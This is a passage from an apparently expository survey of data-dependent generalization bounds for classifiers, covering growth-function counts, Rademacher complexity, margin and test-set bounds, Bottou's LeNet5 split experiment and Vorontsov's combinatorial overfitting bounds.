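For classes on the number line, sorting the sample is enough to compute the count. If the sample contains m different numbers, the earlier counts for thresholds and intervals apply to those m numbers. Unions of at most two intervals produce C(m+1, 0) + C(m+1, 2) + C(m+1, 4) labellings, because each interval has two ends and each end falls in one of m + 1 places. For ten different numbers, that is 386.

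For linear classifiers through the origin, Cover's formula gives the count when the inputs are in general position. Otherwise a program can list the labelings, which is equivalent to enumerating the regions into which n hyperplanes cut the space of weights. The program starts with the two labelings of one input and adds the other inputs one at a time. For each labeling already on the list and each label of the new input, it solves a linear program to check whether any weights produce the extended labeling. This takes at most 2n × T(S) linear programs. With 1,000 inputs and three coordinates, T(S) is at most 999,002, which is manageable. With ten coordinates, T(S) can reach about 5 × 10^21, which is too many labelings for any computer to list.

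Counting the labellings without listing them is still hard in general. For example, a graph (a set of points with lines joining some of them) can be turned into a sample with one input for each line. Each input has a 1 in the coordinate for one end of its line, a −1 in the coordinate for the other end, and 0 elsewhere. A linear classifier then labels each line by which end has the larger weight, which is like drawing an arrow towards that end. These arrows never form a loop, and every loop-free choice of arrows comes from some set of weights. So T(S) is the number of ways to direct the lines without making a loop, which for a triangle is six of the eight possible ways. Nathan Linial proved in 1986 that counting these is #P-complete, which means it is as hard as counting the solutions of any problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. No known algorithm does this in time polynomial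 in the size of the graph.

For some classes, even checking a single labeling is hard. Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest showed in 1988 that deciding whether a network of just three threshold units can produce a given labeling is NP-complete.

The bound uses only ln T(S), however, so it stays valid if T(S) is replaced by any upper limit on the count. For linear classifiers, a convenient limit is L(n, r), where r is the dimension of the subspace the inputs span. Standard linear algebra finds r quickly. For the previous section's 10,000 inputs in a 5-dimensional subspace, L(n, r) equals T(S).

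### Choosing a class by its penalty

The main intended use of T(S) is model selection from an ordered list of classes, as described earlier. If h_k is the classifier with the lowest training error in the k-th class, Bartlett and colleagues choose the class with the smallest value of

R_S(h_k) + sqrt( (12 ln T_k(S) + ln 4) / n ) + sqrt( 80 ln k / n )

The last term accounts for the length of the list. The performance guarantee given earlier, with constants 8.95 and 8.23, applies to this rule. Suppose the sample has 10,000 distinct numbers and the three classes below have training errors of 30%, 12% and 10%.

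| Class | Training error | Penalty for the count | Charge for place in the list | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | 0.300 | 0.106 | 0 | 0.406 |
| Intervals | 0.120 | 0.146 | 0.074 | 0.341 |
| Unions of up to two intervals | 0.100 | 0.201 | 0.094 | 0.395 |

The rule selects intervals. Unions of two intervals fit the sample better by two percentage points, but their penalty is larger by more than that.

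Bartlett and colleagues prove that the method works with any error estimate, not just the one based on T(S), provided that the true risk of h_k exceeds the estimate by more than t with probability at most c × exp(−2mt²), for some constants c and m. The constant m acts as an effective sample size, and is only n/80 for the estimate based on T(S). Adding sqrt(ln k / m) to the k-th estimate divides this probability bound by at least k², so the bounds for an infinite list of classes add up to less than twice the bound for a single class. A better error estimate leads to better selection. Since the count can be hard to compute, Bartlett and colleagues also consider several alternatives.

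### Coarser counts

One alternative is the empirical VC dimension, D(S), the size of the largest subset of the sample that the class shatters. Since T(S) is at most (n+1)^D(S), the penalty can use D(S) × ln(n+1) in place of ln T(S).

For the inputs in the 5-dimensional subspace, D(S) is 5 and the substitution raises the penalty only from 0.20 to 0.24. The increase can be much larger. Suppose a class allows every labelling of 100 of 10,000 inputs but fixes the labels of the other 9,900. Then T(S) is 2^100 and the penalty is 0.29, whereas D(S) is 100 and the substitute penalty is 1.05, which makes the bound vacuous. Bartlett and colleagues note that a more careful analysis removes the factor ln(n+1) but increases the constant. Computing D(S) is still very difficult in general, so the substitution is more convenient only for classes with a known, simple upper limit on D(S).

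Another approach merges labelings that are nearly the same. Lugosi and Nobel (1999), in *Adaptive Model Selection Using Empirical Complexities*, use an empirical cover, a small set of classifiers such that every classifier in the class disagrees with at least one of them on at most a fraction r of the inputs. For example, thresholds on 1,000 distinct numbers produce 1,001 labelings, but ten of these form a cover with r = 0.05. They build the covers on half of the data, choosing r to balance the error from merging against the size of the cover, and use the other half to pick a classifier. They concede that the method is not computationally feasible in general, because finding a smallest cover is hard.

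### Margins

Many classifiers compute a score and compare it with a cut-off. The margin is how far the score falls on the correct side. T(S) counts two labelings separately even if they differ only through tiny changes in the scores, but a method that requires a margin can ignore the difference. This would help with the measurement errors that ruined the count for linear classifiers.

Bartlett and colleagues quote a bound of this kind for linear classifiers. Let B be the length of the longest input, g the required distance from the boundary, and K the number of training examples that the classifier gets wrong or places closer to the boundary than g. With probability at least 1 − delta,

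R(h) ≤ K/n + 27.18 × sqrt( ( (B²/g²)(ln² n + 84) + ln(4/delta) ) / n )

The number of dimensions doesn't appear in the bound, and everything on its right-hand side is easy to compute. But if g is a tenth of B, the second term stays above 1 until n reaches about 28 million. Bartlett and colleagues warn that such estimates may be much worse than those based on the count.

Antos, Kégl and colleagues (2002), in *Data-dependent margin-based generalization bounds for classification*, adapt the empirical VC dimension to scores. A class g-shatters a set of inputs if one can assign a level to each input so that, for every labeling, some scoring function in the class is at least g above the level on the inputs labeled 1 and at least g below it on the others. The empirical fat-shattering dimension is the size of the largest subset of the sample that the class g-shatters. Let d be its value at g/8, and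 let the margin error be the share of training examples with a margin below g. With probability at least 1 − delta, the true risk of every classifier in the class is at most its margin error plus

sqrt( (9d + 12.5 ln(8/delta)) × ln(32en/d) × ln(128n) / n )

With d = 10 and delta = 0.05, this needs about 29,000 examples to fall below 1.

How hard the empirical dimension d is to compute depends on the class. Antos and colleagues study weighted averages of one-dimensional ramp functions, which rise or fall with limited slope between two flat parts. This class g-shatters a set of points exactly when the reciprocals of the gaps between neighbours sum to at most a limit that depends on the slope and g. An algorithm can therefore find the largest shattered subset step by step, in time proportional to n² × d. On 1,000 uniformly distributed points with steep slopes, the empirical dimension was about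 20% below the worst case, and the difference grew as the points became more clustered.

For functions of several variables whose slope is limited, a set is g-shattered when no two of its points are too close together. Finding the largest such subset is NP-hard, although Antos and colleagues computed upper and lower limits on four standard datasets with a greedy method. (This result concerns the fat-shattering dimension and implies nothing about the difficulty of computing T(S).)

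### Flipping half the labels

The maximal discrepancy, M, is defined without a count or a dimension. If the sample is split into two halves of n/2 examples, M is the largest value, over all classifiers in the class, of the error rate on the first half minus the error rate on the second. A flexible class can contain a classifier that does badly on one half and well on the other, even though both halves come from the same distribution.

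Bartlett and colleagues compute M with a trick. Flip every label in the first half and leave the second half alone. An error on an original example in the first half is now a correct answer, so the error rate on the altered sample is

(1 − error on first half + error on second half) / 2

The classifier with the lowest error on the altered sample therefore has the largest discrepancy, M = 1 − 2e, where e is that error. The analyst can compute M by running the learning method once more. If the best classifier errs on 46% of the altered sample, M is 0.08.

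A theorem of Antos and colleagues turns this into a bound. For ordinary classifiers that output 0 or 1, with probability at least 1 − delta and for every h in the class,

R(h) ≤ R_S(h) + M + 3 sqrt( ln(2/delta) / (2n) )

With n = 10,000 and delta = 0.05, the last term is 0.041, so if M = 0.08, the gap is at most about 0.12. Antos and colleagues also show that, up to a small constant factor, the margin version is always at least as good as their fat-shattering bound.

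However, the retraining must find the best classifier on the altered sample. If the method stops too early, e will be too high and M too small, and the resulting bound may be false. Bartlett and colleagues point out that the theorem still applies to a fixed part of the class if the method searches only that part and searches it fully.

### Rademacher complexity

M depends on one particular split. Averaging over random splits gives the empirical Rademacher complexity. Write the labels as −1 and 1, and attach to each input x_i an independent random sign s_i, which is −1 or 1 with equal probability. Then

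Rad(S) = average over the signs of max over h of (1/n) × ( s_1 h(x_1) + … + s_n h(x_n) )

It is 0 for a single classifier, whose agreements and disagreements with the signs cancel on average, and 1 for a class that shatters the sample. Mohri, in *Learning with Infinite Hypothesis Sets*, credits the following bound to Vladimir Koltchinskii and Dmitry Panchenko. With probability at least 1 − delta, for every h in the class,

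R(h) ≤ R_S(h) + Rad(S) + 3 sqrt( ln(2/delta) / (2n) )

The proof uses the ghost sample again, but in a different order from the Vapnik–Chervonenkis proof:

1. Let G be the largest gap R(h) − R_S(h) in the class. Replacing one example changes G by at most 1/n, so McDiarmid's inequality keeps G within sqrt(ln(2/delta)/(2n)) of its mean, except with probability delta/2.
2. The true risk is the average error rate on a ghost sample. So the mean of G is at most the mean of the largest difference between the ghost and training error rates.
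3. Swapping a training example with its ghost partner changes the sign of their contribution to that difference but leaves the distribution as it was. One can therefore multiply each contribution by a random sign.
4. Separating the ghost part from the training part gives twice the average correlation between random signs and errors. An error, as a 0 or a 1, is (1 − y × h(x))/2, so this correlation is half the correlation with labels. The 2 and the half cancel, leaving the mean of Rad(S).
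5. Replacing one example changes Rad(S) by at most 2/n. A second use of McDiarmid's inequality replaces the mean by the value on the sample, at a cost of 2 sqrt(ln(2/delta)/(2n)).

*Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity* (2025) writes this argument in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The paper starts with Rademacher complexity because this measure adapts to the observed sample and works for real-valued losses as well as classification errors.

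The link to T(S) is Massart's lemma:

Rad(S) ≤ sqrt( 2 ln T(S) / n )

To prove it, let Z be the largest value of the sum s_1 h(x_1) + … + s_n h(x_n) over the class. The class contributes only T(S) different sums, one for each labeling. For any u > 0, Jensen's inequality makes exp(u × mean of Z) at most the mean of exp(uZ). The exponential of the largest sum is at most the total of the exponentials of all T(S) sums. Each of those has a mean that factors into n pieces, one for each sign, and each piece is (exp(u) + exp(−u))/2, which is at most exp(u²/2). So

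exp(u × mean of Z) ≤ T(S) × exp(nu²/2)

Taking logarithms and dividing by u shows that the mean of Z is at most ln T(S)/u + nu/2. This bound is smallest at u = sqrt(2 ln T(S)/n), where it equals sqrt(2n ln T(S)). Dividing by n gives the lemma.

Putting the lemma into the Rademacher bound produces another bound in terms of the count:

R(h) ≤ R_S(h) + sqrt( 2 ln T(S) / n ) + 3 sqrt( ln(2/delta) / (2n) )

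This is better than the theorem of Boucheron and colleagues in both terms. The 6 under the root becomes a 2, and the 5 in the confidence term becomes about 2.1. The improvement comes from applying concentration to the gap itself, so the proof never has to estimate the expected number of labelings of 2n inputs from the number on n. On the examples from the previous section, the limits on the gap at delta = 0.05 are:

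| Class and sample | Boucheron and colleagues | Rademacher bound with Massart's lemma |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds, 1,000 distinct numbers | 0.51 | 0.25 |
| Linear, 10,000 inputs in a 5-dimensional subspace | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| The same with measurement errors | 1.19 | 0.67 |
| All classifiers, 10,000 inputs with ten distinct values | 0.16 | 0.08 |

An analyst can estimate Rad(S) itself by simulation. Each draw of the signs acts as a set of random labels, and if the best classifier errs on a fraction e of them, the correlation is 1 − 2e. Younes says this takes a lot of computation, and Mohri notes that each draw requires solving a minimisation problem that is typically hard. But *Rademacher and Gaussian Complexities* (Bartlett and Mendelson, 2002) shows that a single draw gives a usable estimate. With n = 10,000, Rad(S) exceeds the value from one draw by more than 0.025 at most 5% of the time,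 and averaging 100 draws reduces that margin to 0.0025. The warning about incomplete searches applies here too, because a search that misses the best classifier makes the class look simpler than it is.

### What the count misses

Von Luxburg and Schölkopf (2008), in *Statistical Learning Theory: Models, Concepts, and Results*, state that Rademacher complexity usually leads to much sharper bounds than the growth function or the VC dimension. It can also give a much sharper bound than the count for the sample. One example is the class that can label only 100 of 10,000 inputs freely. The best classifier matches the random signs on all 100 free inputs, and on the other 9,900 its agreements and disagreements cancel on average, so Rad(S) is 100/10,000, or 0.01. Massart's lemma, which uses the count, gives sqrt(2 × 69.3/10,000), or 0.118, nearly twelve times as much.

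The lemma is loose here because it treats the labelings as if they could differ on every input. The 9,900 fixed labels contribute nothing on average, so we can drop them and apply the same proof to the 100 free ones, which lowers the limit to 0.0118. The limit falls because the proof now allows for smaller differences between the labelings, even though there are just as many of them.

Two classes can have the same count but very different Rademacher complexities. On 1,000 distinct numbers, thresholds produce 1,001 labelings, and so does the class of classifiers that give label 1 to at most one input. Both classes have an empirical VC dimension of 1, and Massart's lemma bounds the Rademacher complexity of both by 0.118. The class with at most one positive label can match only one more random sign than a fixed labeling does. This raises the sum by 2, so its Rademacher complexity is 2/1,000,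 or 0.002. For thresholds, the complexity is twice the expected maximum of a 1,000-step random walk, divided by 1,000, which is 0.049. For 1,001 labelings chosen by independent coin flips, it would be about 0.10, close to the lemma's bound.

T(S) therefore determines only a range for Rad(S). In *A deep connection between the Vapnik-Chervonenkis entropy and the Rademacher complexity*, Anguita, Ghio and colleagues (2014) use a combinatorial analysis to refine the earlier inequalities between the two quantities. They bound the Rademacher complexity for a given VC entropy, and the entropy for a given Rademacher complexity.

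Voting methods widen the gap further. They take a weighted average of simple classifiers and predict 1 when the average is at least one half. Weighted votes of intervals can produce all 2^n labelings of distinct numbers, so T(S) is useless for them. But the correlation of a weighted average with random signs is the weighted average of the individual correlations, so it cannot exceed that of the best single interval. Bartlett and Mendelson use this to show that the scores of all weighted votes have the same Rademacher complexity as the base class.

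The price is a margin. Antos and colleagues give a bound for votes that uses the entropy of the base class only. If H(S) is that entropy in bits, the true risk of any weighted vote is at most its margin error plus

(4/g) × sqrt( H(S) / n ) + (5 + 12/g) × sqrt( ln(8/delta) / (2n) )

The bound is 0.18 for intervals with a million examples and g = 0.25, which requires the correct label to win at least 75% of the vote. With 10,000 examples, it is vacuous.

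One weakness of Rademacher complexity is that it covers the whole class, including classifiers so poor that no learning method would choose them. When the class contains a very accurate classifier, the gap for the classifier that empirical risk minimisation selects can be of order ln T(S)/n, far below sqrt(ln T(S)/n). Lugosi and Wegkamp (2004), in *Complexity Regularization via Localized Random Penalties*, obtain this smaller order by computing the Rademacher complexity only over classifiers with low training error. The cut-off is 16 times the lowest training error in the class, plus a term that depends on T(S). They chose the constants to keep the proof readable. For thresholds, the cut-off is above 100% until n reaches about 32,000, so in smaller samples it excludes no classifiers, even when the best one makes no training errors.

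### A held-out test set

All these measures are meant to avoid setting data aside. An analyst who instead sets aside m examples and tests a single finished classifier on them can use the bound for one fixed classifier. As in the first section, an error rate of 10% on 1,000 examples gives an upper bound of 13.9% on the true risk at delta = 0.05.

Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, recommends replacing Hoeffding's approximation with the exact binomial calculation. If the classifier makes k errors on the m test examples, the bound is the largest error rate at which the probability of k or fewer errors is at least delta. In the example, this lowers the bound from 13.9% to 11.7%. With no errors, the bound is at most ln(1/delta)/m, or 0.3% for 1,000 examples. Langford calls the test-set bound essentially perfectly tight, because for any classifier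 with a large enough true risk it fails in almost exactly a fraction delta of samples.

More broadly, Langford recommends that researchers report this bound instead of the usual interval of two standard deviations around the observed error. The usual interval can extend below 0 or above 1, and it has zero width when the classifier makes no test errors, even if the test set is small. For 38 errors on 100 test examples, Hoeffding's inequality gives a two-sided 90% confidence interval of 26% to 50%, and the exact calculation gives 30% to 47%.

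The drawback is that the test examples can't be used for training. Langford points out that for some problems and algorithms, those extra examples would have cut the true risk from 0.5 to 0. This is a serious drawback when data are scarce, but matching a training-set bound usually takes few test examples. For the linear classifiers on 10,000 inputs in a 5-dimensional subspace, the Rademacher bound with Massart's lemma limits the gap to 0.124. Hoeffding's inequality gives the same limit with a test set of 98 examples, so holding out 1% of the data is enough.

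Bottou's general argument in *Rejoinder* compares the gap of a training-set bound, which is of order sqrt(ln T(S)/n), with that of a test-set bound, which is of order 1/√m. The two are equal in order when m = n/ln T(S), so the share of data to hold out is inversely proportional to the logarithm of the count. A richer class needs a smaller share because its training-set bound is worse. For the linear example, the formula gives 291 test examples, or 2.9% of the data, and an allowance of 0.072.

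Test sets also work for model selection. Bartlett and colleagues compare the four estimates within their general theorem. For each estimate, the expected true risk of the selected classifier exceeds the lowest true risk in the k-th class by at most a complexity term plus an additional term. The table gives this additional term for the tenth class with 10,000 training examples.

| Error estimate | Complexity term, on average | Surcharge |
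|---|---|---|
| Number of labelings | sqrt( (12 ln T(S) + ln 4) / n ) | 0.218 |
| Maximal discrepancy | M | 0.117 |
| Rademacher complexity | Rad(S) | 0.073 |
| Test set of 2,000 further examples | the actual gap between true and training error | 0.050 |

The test-set method has the smallest extra penalty here, and its complexity term is the actual amount of overfitting rather than an upper bound on it. Bartlett and colleagues add that this method recovers the main result of Lugosi and Nobel with a much simpler estimate.

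Even when the sample is too small to spare any test examples, Bottou suggests using cross-validation instead of a training-set bound. Cross-validation splits the data into parts and, for each part in turn, trains a classifier on the other parts and tests it on that one. Bottou would then average the predictions of the resulting classifiers. Bottou argues for continuing to work on training-set bounds because making them accurate forces researchers to discover how learning methods behave, and those discoveries can lead to better algorithms.

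## Why are the bounds loose even for small problems?

In the previous section, a test set of 98 examples gave as tight a limit as the best count-based bound on 10,000 training examples, even though the problem was one that suits the count. Bottou, in *Making Vapnik-Chervonenkis bounds accurate*, lists five places where the Vapnik–Chervonenkis argument loses accuracy:

- **Worst-case distribution.** The bound must hold for the distribution that produces the largest gaps, and real data may produce smaller ones.
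- **Uniformity.** The bound covers every classifier in the class, including those that no sensible learning method would choose.
- **Symmetrisation.** The step from the true risk to the error rate on a ghost sample is conservative.
- **Capacity.** The VC dimension gives only an upper limit on the number of labelings.
- **Union bound.** The proof adds up failure probabilities as though no two classifiers ever failed together.

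Counting labelings on the sample removes the capacity loss, because T(S) is the actual number of labelings. It also removes the part of the worst-case distribution loss that depends on the inputs, but not the part that depends on the labels, which T(S) ignores. The losses from uniformity and the union bound stay the same, and the loss from symmetrisation grows because the analyst must also estimate the count for the ghost inputs.

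### Leaving out the true risk

Bottou avoids symmetrisation by bounding a different quantity. He splits 2n labeled examples at random into a training half and a test half, with every split equally likely, and bounds the difference between the error rates on the two halves, which is what most machine-learning experiments measure. This setup involves no unknown distribution, and the test half replaces the ghost sample. Bottou, Le Cun and Vapnik had already derived such bounds in *Predicting Learning Curves without the Ground Truth Hypothesis* (1999).

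Each classifier has an error pattern, a string of 2n digits with a 1 for each example it gets wrong. Let v be the share of 1s. For one fixed pattern, the two error rates differ by more than

2 sqrt( v(1 − v) × ln(2/η) / n )

in approximately a fraction η of the splits, or fewer. If there are K patterns to consider, the union bound multiplies η by K. Setting Kη to one half gives a bound on the median difference:

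2 sqrt( v(1 − v) × ln(4K) / n )

The labels now affect the bound, because a low v makes it smaller. The bound is still loose because it must hold uniformly, which determines how many patterns K must include, and because it uses the union bound.

### The experiment with LeNet5

Bottou tested this on LeNet5, a convolutional network for recognising handwritten digits, with 60,000 adjustable parameters. The data were 1,000 examples from MNIST, a standard collection of such digits. In each of 1,000 trials, Bottou split them at random into two halves of 500 and trained the network on one half, starting from the same initial weights. The median training error was 0.075 and the median test error was 0.14. The median difference, divided by sqrt(v(1 − v)), was 0.21.

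A network this large can presumably produce every error pattern on 1,000 examples, so K is 2^1000, or about 10^301. The resulting bound on the median test error is 1.25, which is vacuous.

But training doesn't reach every pattern. Bottou therefore counts only the patterns that the learning algorithm produces on at least one of the possible splits. The union bound remains valid, because this set depends on the 1,000 examples and the algorithm but not on which split happens to occur. (The next section describes large networks for which even a restriction of this kind fails to rescue uniform bounds.)

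The bound would match the observed test error if K, the number of patterns, were 62. A much larger K would still give a useful bound, because the bound depends on K through its logarithm. The bound on the median test error is about 0.22 with 10^8 patterns and about 0.32 with 10^20.

Bottou then tried to measure K by training on 18,000 random splits, and obtained 18,000 different patterns. If there were only 10^8 patterns, 18,000 runs would include a repeat about 80% of the time, by the birthday-problem calculation. So K is probably above 10^8. But this is only a lower limit, and a guarantee requires an upper one. The only certain upper limit is the number of splits, about 10^299, which again makes the bound vacuous.

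### Different patterns that are nearly the same

The 18,000 patterns were all distinct but fairly similar. The Hamming distance between two patterns is the number of examples on which they disagree, and Bottou found that nearly all pairs were about 75 apart. When Bottou shuffled the digits within each pattern to imitate networks that err independently of one another, the typical distance rose to about 180.

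At an error rate of about 10%, each network misclassifies about 100 of the 1,000 digits. If the two networks' errors were independent, they would share about 10 of them, so their distance would be 100 + 100 − 20 = 180. A distance of 75 means they share about 62. Bottou confirmed the cause by measuring how often each digit changed from right to wrong between runs. Only a fraction of the digits changed, and the network classified the rest either correctly every time or wrongly every time.

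The union bound is accurate only when failures rarely coincide. If the failures are pairwise independent and their probabilities add up to 0.05, the chance of at least one failure is between 0.04875 and 0.05, so the bound is nearly exact. But if all K patterns were almost identical, they would fail on almost the same splits, and the sum could be nearly K times too large.

### Grouping the patterns into balls

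Bottou's repair is to count groups of similar patterns. A ball of radius c contains every pattern within Hamming distance c of its centre. Changing one digit of a pattern changes the difference between the two error rates by 1/n, so a pattern in the ball can show a difference at most c/n larger than the centre's. If N balls cover all the patterns that the algorithm reaches, the bound on the median difference becomes

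c/n + 2 sqrt( v(1 − v) × ln(4N) / n )

Bottou built a cover by going through the patterns one at a time and making a pattern a new centre whenever no existing ball contained it. After 10,000 runs, one ball of radius 120 was enough, but balls of radius 50 required 3,317 centres. For smaller radii, the number kept growing with every batch of runs.

The cover may miss patterns that have not yet appeared, so Bottou also adds to the failure probability the chance that a new run lands outside the existing balls. If s further runs in a row all land inside them, that chance is at most about 3/s, with 95% confidence.

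The resulting bounds are within a factor of two of the observed test error. At radius 50, the radius contributes 50/500 = 0.10 to the bound and the number of balls, 3,317, contributes slightly more, giving a bound of about 0.28 on the median test error. Using a single ball of radius 120 removes almost all of the contribution from the number of balls, but the radius alone then contributes 0.24.

The term c/n is very conservative because it allows for all 50 disagreements between a pattern and its centre pushing the difference in the same direction. In a random split they would mostly cancel, and the typical effect would be √50/500, or 0.014, instead of 0.10. Chaining, the method of successively finer approximations, exploits this cancellation, and Bottou recommends it as the next refinement. The experiment also used only one network, one set of 1,000 digits and one choice of initial weights.

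### Splitting and connectivity

Konstantin Vorontsov studied the same random splits mathematically. His *Recent Advances on Generalization Bounds* (2011) attributes the looseness of the Vapnik–Chervonenkis bound to two properties of real classes that its proof does not use. The first is splitting, which means that the classifiers fall into layers by their number of errors, and the layers with few errors contain few classifiers. In an example with linear classifiers and ten points, one error pattern has no errors, five have one error and eight have two. The second is connectivity, which means that many classifiers have neighbours that differ from them on a single example. Such neighbours tend to fail together.

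The effect of each property is easiest to see with thresholds. Suppose there are 200 different numbers, all with correct label 1, and we split them into a training half and a test half of 100 each. A classifier that predicts 1 above a cut-off makes one error for each number below the cut-off, so there are 201 possible error patterns, including the one with no errors. We want the probability of a test error more than five percentage points above the training error.

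| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Chance of such a gap for the threshold that empirical risk minimisation selects, with ties broken in the worst way | 0.014 |
| Chance that at least one of the 201 thresholds has such a gap | 0.70 |
| Sum of the 201 separate chances, as in the union bound | about 32 |

Empirical risk minimisation selects a threshold with no training errors. In the worst case it moves the cut-off up to the lowest number in the training half, so the gap exceeds five points only if the six lowest numbers all land in the test half. Requiring the bound to hold for all 201 thresholds multiplies this probability by 48, mostly because of thresholds with dozens of errors that the method would never select. The union bound then multiplies it by a similar factor, 45, because it adds the thresholds' separate probabilities even though neighbouring thresholds have nearly the same gap.

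Vorontsov's general bound corrects for both. It applies to empirical risk minimisation that breaks ties by taking the classifier with the most test errors. Such a method can select a classifier a only if the split meets two conditions:

1. Suppose another classifier errs only where a does, but not everywhere that a does. Every example that only a gets wrong must then be in the test half. Otherwise the other classifier would have fewer training errors. Let r be the number of examples that this condition places in the test half.
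2. Suppose a neighbour makes the same errors as a and one more. The extra example must then be in the training half. Otherwise the neighbour would tie with a on the training half, and the method would prefer it for its extra test error. Let q be the number of examples that this condition places in the training half.

A random split into equal halves puts all q + r examples in the required halves with probability of about 2^−(q+r). For 200 examples and q = r = 2, the exact figure is 0.063. The bound multiplies this probability by the chance of a large gap given that placement, then sums the results over all error patterns. If q = r = 0 for every classifier, it becomes the ordinary union bound. A classifier with many neighbours (large q) or many avoidable errors (large r) contributes almost nothing to the sum.

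For the thresholds above, this bound is exact and gives 0.014. It is also exact for certain grids of classifiers in several dimensions. Vorontsov (2010) derives exact probabilities for several other artificial families in *Exact combinatorial bounds on the probability of overfitting for empirical risk minimization*.

Both splitting and similarity are needed to keep overfitting low. Vorontsov (2009), in *Splitting and similarity phenomena in the sets of classifiers*, estimated their effects separately on a chain of classifiers and found reasonably low probabilities of overfitting only when the chain had both. Vorontsov's (2016) lecture slides, *Теоретические и прикладные аспекты статистического обучения*, report a similar simulation with 100 training and 100 test examples. Very large families with both properties hardly overfitted, whereas as few as 30 classifiers with neither could overfit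 badly.

### How large is the overestimate?

According to the 2016 slides, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis bound is too large by a factor of 10^8 to 10^11. Ishkina (2025), in *Комбинаторные оценки переобучения пороговых решающих правил*, a dissertation supervised by Vorontsov, cites a range of 6 to 12 orders of magnitude. According to both works, the main cause is that the bound does not depend on the particular sample.

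These factors apply to the probability of a large gap, and the bound on the gap depends only on their logarithm. The natural logarithm of 10^11 is about 25, so with 1,000 training examples, overestimating the probability by a factor of 10^11 would raise a bound on the gap from 0.05 to about 0.17, which is a serious loss but far smaller than a factor of 10^11.

The slides also state that the bound requires 10^6 to 10^10 training examples where 100 to 1,000 are enough. The factor of 10^11 alone cannot explain this difference, because it adds only about 10,000 examples for a permitted gap of 0.05. The larger figures must involve much smaller gaps or very rich classes.

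Ishkina points out that the corrected bound is exact for thresholds only when some threshold makes no errors, which almost never happens in real problems. Otherwise, the splitting-and-connectivity bound is again too high, and so are several refinements of it. Ishkina gives an algorithm that computes the exact worst-case probability for thresholds, but its running time grows with the fifth power of the number of examples. A neural network trained to approximate the algorithm's output reduces this to the second power, with an average error of 2.8%.

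### Counting only the good classifiers

Vorontsov's bound requires the labels of the test half. For finite classes, Langford and McAllester, in *Computable Shell Decomposition Bounds*, take advantage of splitting using only the training errors. To decide whether a classifier's true risk could be as high as some value p, they need to count only the classifiers whose true risk is about p. These true risks are unknown, but most classifiers have a training error close to their true risk. So they count the classifiers with a training error near p instead, and double the count to be safe.

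Suppose that n = 1,000, that one classifier makes no training errors, and that 10^40 others each err on at least 40% of the sample. "Near" then means within 0.10. At delta = 0.05, a finite-class bound that uses the perfect training score limits the classifier's true risk to 0.091, because it allows for all 10^40 others. Langford and McAllester's bound limits it to 0.012. None of the others could plausibly have a true risk below 0.3, and even among 10^40 classifiers with a true risk of 0.3 or more, there is almost no chance that any would get a perfect score.

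The gain depends on a clear separation between good and bad classifiers. Training errors are more spread out than true risks, so some bad classifiers look better than they are and are counted, which reduces the gain. In very rich classes, this loss persists however large the sample is.

For infinite classes, Zhivotovskiy and Hanneke (2016), in *Localization of VC Classes*, combine both ideas in a quantity called local entropy, which counts clearly different labelings close to one classifier. They assume that the best possible classifier belongs to the class and that noise is limited. On every input, the more likely label must have probability at least (1 + h)/2 for some positive h, so h = 1 means no noise and h = 0.5 means that labels are right at least 75% of the time. The definition has three steps:

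1. Choose a distance g and a classifier, and keep only the labelings of the n inputs that differ from that classifier's labeling on at most g/h inputs.
2. Among these, find the largest set in which every two labelings differ on more than g/2 inputs. The local entropy at g is the natural logarithm of the size of this set, for the worst sample, the worst classifier and the worst distance of g or more.
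3. Find the largest whole number g for which h × g is no more than the local entropy at g. Call it g*.

Empirical risk minimisation then selects a classifier whose true risk exceeds the lowest in the class by an amount of order g*/n + ln(1/delta)/(nh).

For thresholds without noise, 21 labelings lie within distance 10 of a given cut-off in the middle of a large sample, and we can choose at most four of them so that every pair is more than 5 apart. These numbers do not change as the sample grows, so g* stays at 1 and the excess risk is of order 1/n. Counting all n + 1 labelings instead gives ln(n + 1)/n, which is about seven times as large at n = 1,000.

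Zhivotovskiy and Hanneke prove a related result for the noise-free case, using the growth function directly. The selected classifier's true risk is of order ln G(m)/n, plus a confidence term, where m is the smaller of n and the class's star number. The star number is the largest number of inputs for which the class contains one classifier and, for each input, another that disagrees with it on that input and none of the others. For thresholds it is 2, because only the inputs on either side of the cut-off can change label alone, so the growth function is evaluated at 2 instead of n. For intervals it is infinite, because a classifier that labels every input 0 can be changed on any one input alone by placing a tiny interval around it. Then m equals n, and localisation leaves the logarithm of n in place.

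Local entropies explain where the logarithm of n comes from, but they don't give a numerical bound for a given dataset. The theorems leave their constants unspecified. The definition compares labelings on inputs but takes the worst sample, so the result is not data-dependent. *Optimal learning via local entropies and sample compression* (2017) instead measures distances under the actual distribution and avoids symmetrisation. This can give better rates for favourable distributions, but an analyst would have to know the distribution to use it.

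### Explaining a gap and predicting one

Bottou's count requires thousands of training runs and the labels of the test half. Anyone who has those labels can compute the test error directly in a fraction of the time. Bottou accepts this as a valid criticism of using the count to measure error.

Vovk (2015), in a published comment on Bottou's chapter, made the objection more precise. According to Bottou's rejoinder, Vovk distinguished four levels of data dependence. Each level can make a bound more accurate but also less useful for prediction, because the bound depends on more quantities that are unknown when the prediction is due. Bottou's bounds belong to the last level, "data super-dependence". Bounds from this and earlier sections can illustrate such a scale:

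| Information that the bound uses | Example |
|---|---|
| No data, only the class and the sample size | VC-dimension bound |
| The training sample | Bound based on T(S) |
| The training sample and the test inputs, without their labels | Count over all 20,000 scans in the hospital example |
| All the examples with all their labels | Bottou's and Vorontsov's counts |

Vovk's comment also raised the difference between random splitting and independent sampling. Random splitting requires only exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the examples is equally likely. Independent examples from one distribution are exchangeable, but exchangeable examples need not be independent. In Bottou's illustration, a single coin toss decides whether the entire sample comes from a normal distribution centred at x or from one centred at y. The examples are exchangeable, and any two halves of the sample will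 look alike. But the sample average will be close to x or to y, not to the expected value halfway between them, however large the sample.

Bottou considers this realistic, because uncontrolled circumstances affect every effort to collect data. If a hospital's scans all come from one badly calibrated machine, a bound for random splits will correctly describe the agreement between the two halves but will not cover scans from other machines. The bound also does not cover training on a larger set. Bottou's example is a method that fits a polynomial whose degree grows with the number of examples. Even if the method tests well after training on n examples, it could still overfit when trained on all 2n.

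Bottou replies that measuring and understanding are separate aims. We can't tell from a test score why the gap is small. The experiment showed that networks trained on different halves make mostly the same errors. If even a bound computed from all the labels is inaccurate unless it accounts for this overlap, Bottou expects that accurate bounds on the true risk will have to account for it too.

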